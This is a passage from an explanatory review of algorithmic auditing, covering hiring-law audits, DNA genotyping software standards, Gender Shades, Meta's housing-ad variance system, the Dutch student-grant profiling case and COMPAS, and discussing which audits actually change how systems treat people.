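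Lam and colleagues modelled their *criterion audit* on financial auditing. The auditor learns how the system works and gives the company a public list of criteria. The company submits evidence for each one, and the auditor verifies it, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes an opinion, and the company receives a certificate stating the outcome.

The authors' firm has used this method for audits under New York's law since 2022, with two added requirements that the law omits. The company must have someone accountable for bias who can influence changes to the product, and it must have assessed the product's risks. These additions can show that the legally required figures leave out a known problem. For example, a risk assessment might reveal that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, which would make an impact ratio based on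 all the pages misleading.

Lam and colleagues do not report whether companies audited in this way discriminate less, and they disclose a business interest in audits. They also warn that little stops auditors from making audits easy to pass. An auditor who adopts stricter rules than the law requires may lose clients to one who doesn't. This can lead to *audit-washing*, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look acceptable.

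### Meeting a standard and missing its purpose

The usual remedy for weak audits is a standard that every auditor must meet, but *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard can be weak too. The paper examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use to interpret samples that may contain several people's DNA. The developer of STRmix, a leading product, reported in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

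An analyst enters data from the crime-scene sample, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if only other people did.

Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory must test it on samples whose contributors are known. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, covers these tests. One of their main purposes is to establish which samples the software is unreliable for, so that the laboratory doesn't use it on them. Some judges have excluded results from samples outside a laboratory's tested range, and at least one has counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

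Jin and colleagues compared five audit reports on STRmix, from four laboratories, with each of the standard's requirements and concluded that all five could be interpreted as compliant. None of the reports used the failures observed in its audit to limit the kinds of DNA sample the software may analyse.

Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case would not know. The New York City medical examiner's laboratory used analysts' estimates instead, and these were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. If the software erred on 1% of samples when the number was right and 10% when it was wrong, and the number was wrong for 25 of every 40 samples, the overall error rate would be about 6.6%. An audit that used the true numbers would report 1%.

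Other gaps arose because nobody had defined failure beforehand. In the Maryland State Police's tests, false positives reached 1.3% and false negatives 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but the report had not specified what rates would be unacceptable. An earlier New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

The standard's wording allows all this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, but they need not measure how wrong numbers affect accuracy. They must test samples like those in their casework but need not state what their casework samples are. They must perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard doesn't define "sufficient". To check how consistent the software's results were, one laboratory used a single four-person sample and another used eight samples.

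The study deliberately uses the most permissive reading of each ambiguous requirement, and an accrediting body might be stricter. Only one of the five reports claims to comply with ASB 018, and three were written before it existed. The five came from a voluntary public collection, while dozens of other laboratories use STRmix. The study therefore shows what the standard permits, but not how often laboratories take advantage of it. Two of its authors regularly testify as experts in cases involving software like STRmix.

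If laboratories can meet a new standard without changing what they already do, the standard makes their work look more credible without improving it. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards state who must do each task, the minimum they must do and which steps must come first. Before testing, for example, a laboratory would have to publish its acceptable error rates and the range of samples it handles. It could still choose its own figures, but a court could see whether the software had met them.

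### What procedural audits can catch

Defenders of procedural audits can reply that tests of outputs also miss important failures. Automated accounts could not have revealed that X was unable to produce a risk assessment it claimed to have made, and they cannot check whether a platform keeps records for regulators or trains its moderators. Solarova and colleagues accept this point and propose behavioural tests as a supplement to the existing audits.

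Procedural checks can also come earlier than behavioural tests. The DSA requires a risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on systemic risks. Albert notes that TikTok withdrew its Lite Rewards programme, which gave users points for activities such as watching videos, from the EU after neglecting this step. A behavioural test could have measured the programme's effects only once people were using it. In at least three first-round audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditor recommended clearer rules on when staff must do this assessment. Without a clear rule, a team could launch a harmful feature before anyone had considered the risk.

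The reply is a good reason to keep procedural audits, but it doesn't justify using them to settle questions about how a system behaves. An auditor can check a company's records to see whether it assessed a risk, but has to examine teenagers' feeds to see whether they are shown profiled advertisements. The answer to either question can help the auditor investigate the other. For example, FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommender system affected systemic risks, a finding that should lead to a test of the recommender system itself.

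## Do audits change how systems treat people?

An audit can be valid, reproducible and independent and still not change how a system treats people. Few people have tried to find out whether an audit changed a system, which requires measuring the system again and estimating how it would have changed without the audit. The clearest attempt followed *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph.

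### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. They used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, with similar numbers of men and women and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of them and none of the lighter-skinned men.

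No law required the companies to respond. The researchers sent them the results in December 2017 and published the companies' names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers first contacted it, and the other two companies took about six months.

For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

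| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

The audit probably caused much of the improvement. The named companies' error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft both cited the audit when they announced their new versions. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had gaps in 2018 about as large as those of the named companies a year earlier. Their gaps should have been smaller if the whole industry had been improving for other reasons.

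The comparison would be stronger if someone had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 45 points then, it would have fallen by almost 14 points without anyone naming the company, and we could credit the audit only with the other companies' improvement beyond that. Kairos was also an imperfect comparison because its chief executive had responded publicly to the audit.

### Did the companies improve only on the test?

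A company can improve its score by preparing for a particular test. The researchers had not released their photographs before the follow-up, so the companies could not train on them. But the original paper described the test well enough for IBM to build its own version. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its product was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%.

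In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on new tasks, using 20 new photographs of each of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). In gender classification, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft (about one photograph in 400) and 0.5 for Amazon (about two in 400). Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap of 19.1 points.

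The improvement therefore extended to photographs of other people. Amazon's result also adds to the evidence that naming companies leads them to improve their products, since its gap had been 31.4 points before the 2018 follow-up named it. But celebrities are probably an easy test. Microsoft's product could identify the person in 98.7% of the photographs, and companies may have trained their products on the same faces.

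The products were much less accurate at estimating age. For both Microsoft and Amazon, accuracy differed by about 29 percentage points between the best and worst groups. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. That may be right, but nobody had measured the age gap before the audits, and age is a harder task. Even Microsoft's product, the most accurate of the three, came within eight years of a person's actual age only 74% of the time.

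Better gender classification is also weak evidence of how police treat people. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least temporarily. Campaigners had cited *Gender Shades* when they asked for such limits. But the companies acted during mass protests against police racism, so the audit's contribution is unclear.

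### Facebook's housing advertisements

A court could compel Facebook to act, which nobody could do with the facial recognition companies. Journalists, civil rights groups and academics had found discrimination in how the platform targeted or delivered advertisements. In 2019 Facebook settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance and introduced Special Ad Audiences, a supposedly fairer tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. An audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues then found that the tool's audiences were still biased.

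The US housing department had also brought a complaint, which it referred to the Justice Department. The case settled in June 2022. Facebook's owner, Meta, paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing. It also agreed to build a system to even out who sees housing advertisements. The two sides agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, with oversight to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

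Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it. For each group, it takes the difference between the group's actual share of impressions (displays of the advertisement) and the share it would receive if delivery matched the eligible audience. The variance is half the sum of these differences. If men and women should each receive 50% of impressions, but men receive 40% and women 60%, the variance is (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 percentage points. The system then adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the actual shares closer to those of the eligible audience. Meta had to keep the variance within 10 points by gender for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81%.

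Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, checks compliance by recalculating the figures from data that Meta supplies. It runs no test advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* reports results from 36 pairs of test advertisements. The advertisements in each pair were identical except for a housing label on one, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured variance by race, the variance exceeded 10 points without the system and was below 10 points with it.

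The researchers could not see Meta's target for each audience, so they estimated it from the average of the advertisements the system had adjusted. This may make those advertisements look closer to the target than they were. But the change is obvious without the estimate. An advertisement for a hair product went to audiences that were 60% to 65% black without the system and 43% to 44% black with it.

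Advertisements under Meta's system also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it, so part of the equality came from showing it to fewer people. When the researchers instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so the lost reach and added cost were avoidable.

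The settlement's targets also had gaps. They counted impressions rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would qualify as perfectly balanced. They also gave small and large advertisements equal weight. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. If housing advertisements followed the same pattern, Meta could have met its 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers do not show that it did.

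Meta also volunteered to use the system for job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product advertisement as a job or credit one, its audiences were still 55% to 60% black, much as they were without the system. They tested only one advertisement this way, on three audiences, but the result suggests that the binding targets achieved far more than the voluntary promise. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, instead proposes asking users what housing, job and credit advertisements they want, rather than relying on the platform's prediction of what is relevant to them.

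### Twitter's cropping tool and Dutch student grants

Twitter withdrew a biased tool without a court order. The tool cropped photographs for previews, and in 2020 users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces over black ones. They tested it by posting pictures that contained both. Twitter's researchers ran a larger test and reported a departure from equal treatment of 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. In 2021 the company began showing most photographs uncropped on phones. It also published the code and offered prizes for finding other biases (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?*).

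After Twitter dropped its automatic cropping tool and showed whole photographs, a repeat audit had little left to measure. But the company gave up almost nothing by dropping the tool, so the case is weak evidence that companies will abandon a biased product that makes money. The testing also depended on an internal team, which Twitter disbanded after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

In the Netherlands, the government agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents, and from 2012 it used a risk profile to help choose which students' addresses to check. The profile gave higher risk scores to students who were young, in vocational education or living close to their parents. In 2023 Dutch journalists reported that the students accused of fraud were overwhelmingly from migrant backgrounds. DUO then stopped using the profile. The education minister could compel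 it to act, although the journalists could not.

The accounting firm PwC and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, then examined the checks. DUO held no data on students' origins, so Algorithm Audit used figures from the national statistics office. The investigations found that students from migrant backgrounds were far more likely to face checks, although the profile did not include origin. The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

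Repayment was possible because DUO had a record of every student it had penalised. Nobody could draw up a similar list of people who missed a flat because Facebook never showed them the advertisement. But repayment does not show that DUO's later checks are fair. To test that, an auditor would have to compare the origins of the students DUO now checks with those of all students who receive the grant.

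### An audit that left the tool in use

ProPublica's 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is one of the most famous AI audits, but courts went on using the tool. No regulator had the power to order a correction, and Northpointe, the developer, rejected the finding of bias. Two months after the audit, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS scores as long as they received a written warning about the tool's limits.

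Birhane and colleagues credit the COMPAS audit with setting a precedent for the whole field, and it prompted years of research on fairness. But it did little to help defendants who received COMPAS scores the following year. The outcome may have differed from that of the Microsoft audit partly because Northpointe, which made COMPAS, could defend its tool under another reasonable definition of fairness, while Microsoft could hardly defend misclassifying a fifth of darker-skinned women.

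### Which audits get results?

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022, along with examples of audits by other kinds of organisation. They judged that journalists' audits had the most impact. The table gives some of their examples.

| Auditor | What followed |
|---|---|
| Journalists | The end of an algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients |
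| Civil society | A court order that stopped automated welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
| Lawyers acting for affected people | The end of a British algorithm for sorting visa applications |
| Regulators | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok for misusing children's data |
| Academics | Better products after *Gender Shades*, but no clear effect from most studies |
| Consultancies | Mostly unknown, because clients keep much of the work private |

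The successful audits tended to name a specific target and make specific demands. The auditors often worked with the people affected, and publicised their results or presented them in court. Birhane and colleagues consider these features more important than whether the auditor was internal or external, or whether the audit came before or after a product's release. Academic papers often stopped at measurement, and only 14% of the abstracts of papers auditing products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability.

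A change that follows an audit may have had another cause. HireVue announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces after it had commissioned an audit from ORCAA, but also after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. Pressure is not always necessary, since the manufacturer of the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied worked with them on a fix. Publishing an audit may achieve little if nobody has to act on the results, as with New York's hiring audits.

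### The audits that people remember

People write more about audits that led to change, which affects the comparison between types of auditor. Birhane and colleagues searched systematically for academic papers but chose prominent examples from the other fields. Suppose academics and journalists each carry out 300 audits, and 15 in each group lead to change. A reviewer who reads all 300 academic audits will find a success rate of 5%. If the reviewer reads only the journalists' 20 best-known audits, 12 of which led to change, the rate will be 60%. Journalists may well be more effective, but this kind of review cannot show by how much.

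Companies also seldom publish internal audits, so outsiders rarely learn when an audit has stopped a product. Costanza-Chock and colleagues mention an exception, a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The press revealed this in 2018. The published record could therefore overstate how often public audits work and understate how often internal ones do.

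A randomised trial would give a better answer. An auditor could test 40 hiring tools, publish the results and vendors' names for 20 chosen at random, and retest all 40 a year later using fresh CVs. If the gap between groups shrank more among the named tools than among the others, naming probably caused the extra improvement. However, applicants would face the unnamed tools for another year without knowing the results. The auditor could shorten the delay, or send every vendor its own results at the start and test only the effect of publicity. The Gujarat pollution experiment also used random assignment, and it gives stronger evidence that better audits can change behaviour than any of the AI cases.

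### Distraction or evidence?

Some critics think audits draw attention away from stronger regulation. An audit tests how well a system works, which can imply that an accurate version would be acceptable. Raji and colleagues argue that gender classification software can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it meets its accuracy target. Fixing a disparity can also cause new harm. After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more diverse set of faces from photographs on Flickr, without the consent of the people pictured. Birhane and colleagues add that audits cannot address some harms, such as the concentration of corporate power or the way surveillance discourages people from speaking freely.

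Defenders of audits reply that regulators and courts need evidence before they can act. Members of Congress and civil rights groups cited *Gender Shades* in letters about police use of facial recognition, and the investigations of Facebook's advertising helped make the case for changing how Facebook delivers ads. Without outside tests, Meta could have pointed to its voluntary promise on job advertisements, and nobody could have shown how little the promise changed.

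The defenders are right that audits that expose a problem make it harder to argue against regulation. The critics have a much stronger case when an audit is used to approve a system. *Saving Face* warned that several American proposals would have made results from tests such as *Gender Shades* a condition for accrediting facial recognition or lifting a moratorium on it. Under such a rule, Microsoft could have presented its 1.5-point gap as evidence of safety, although the test measured whether its software could tell men from women, not whether police would arrest the right person.
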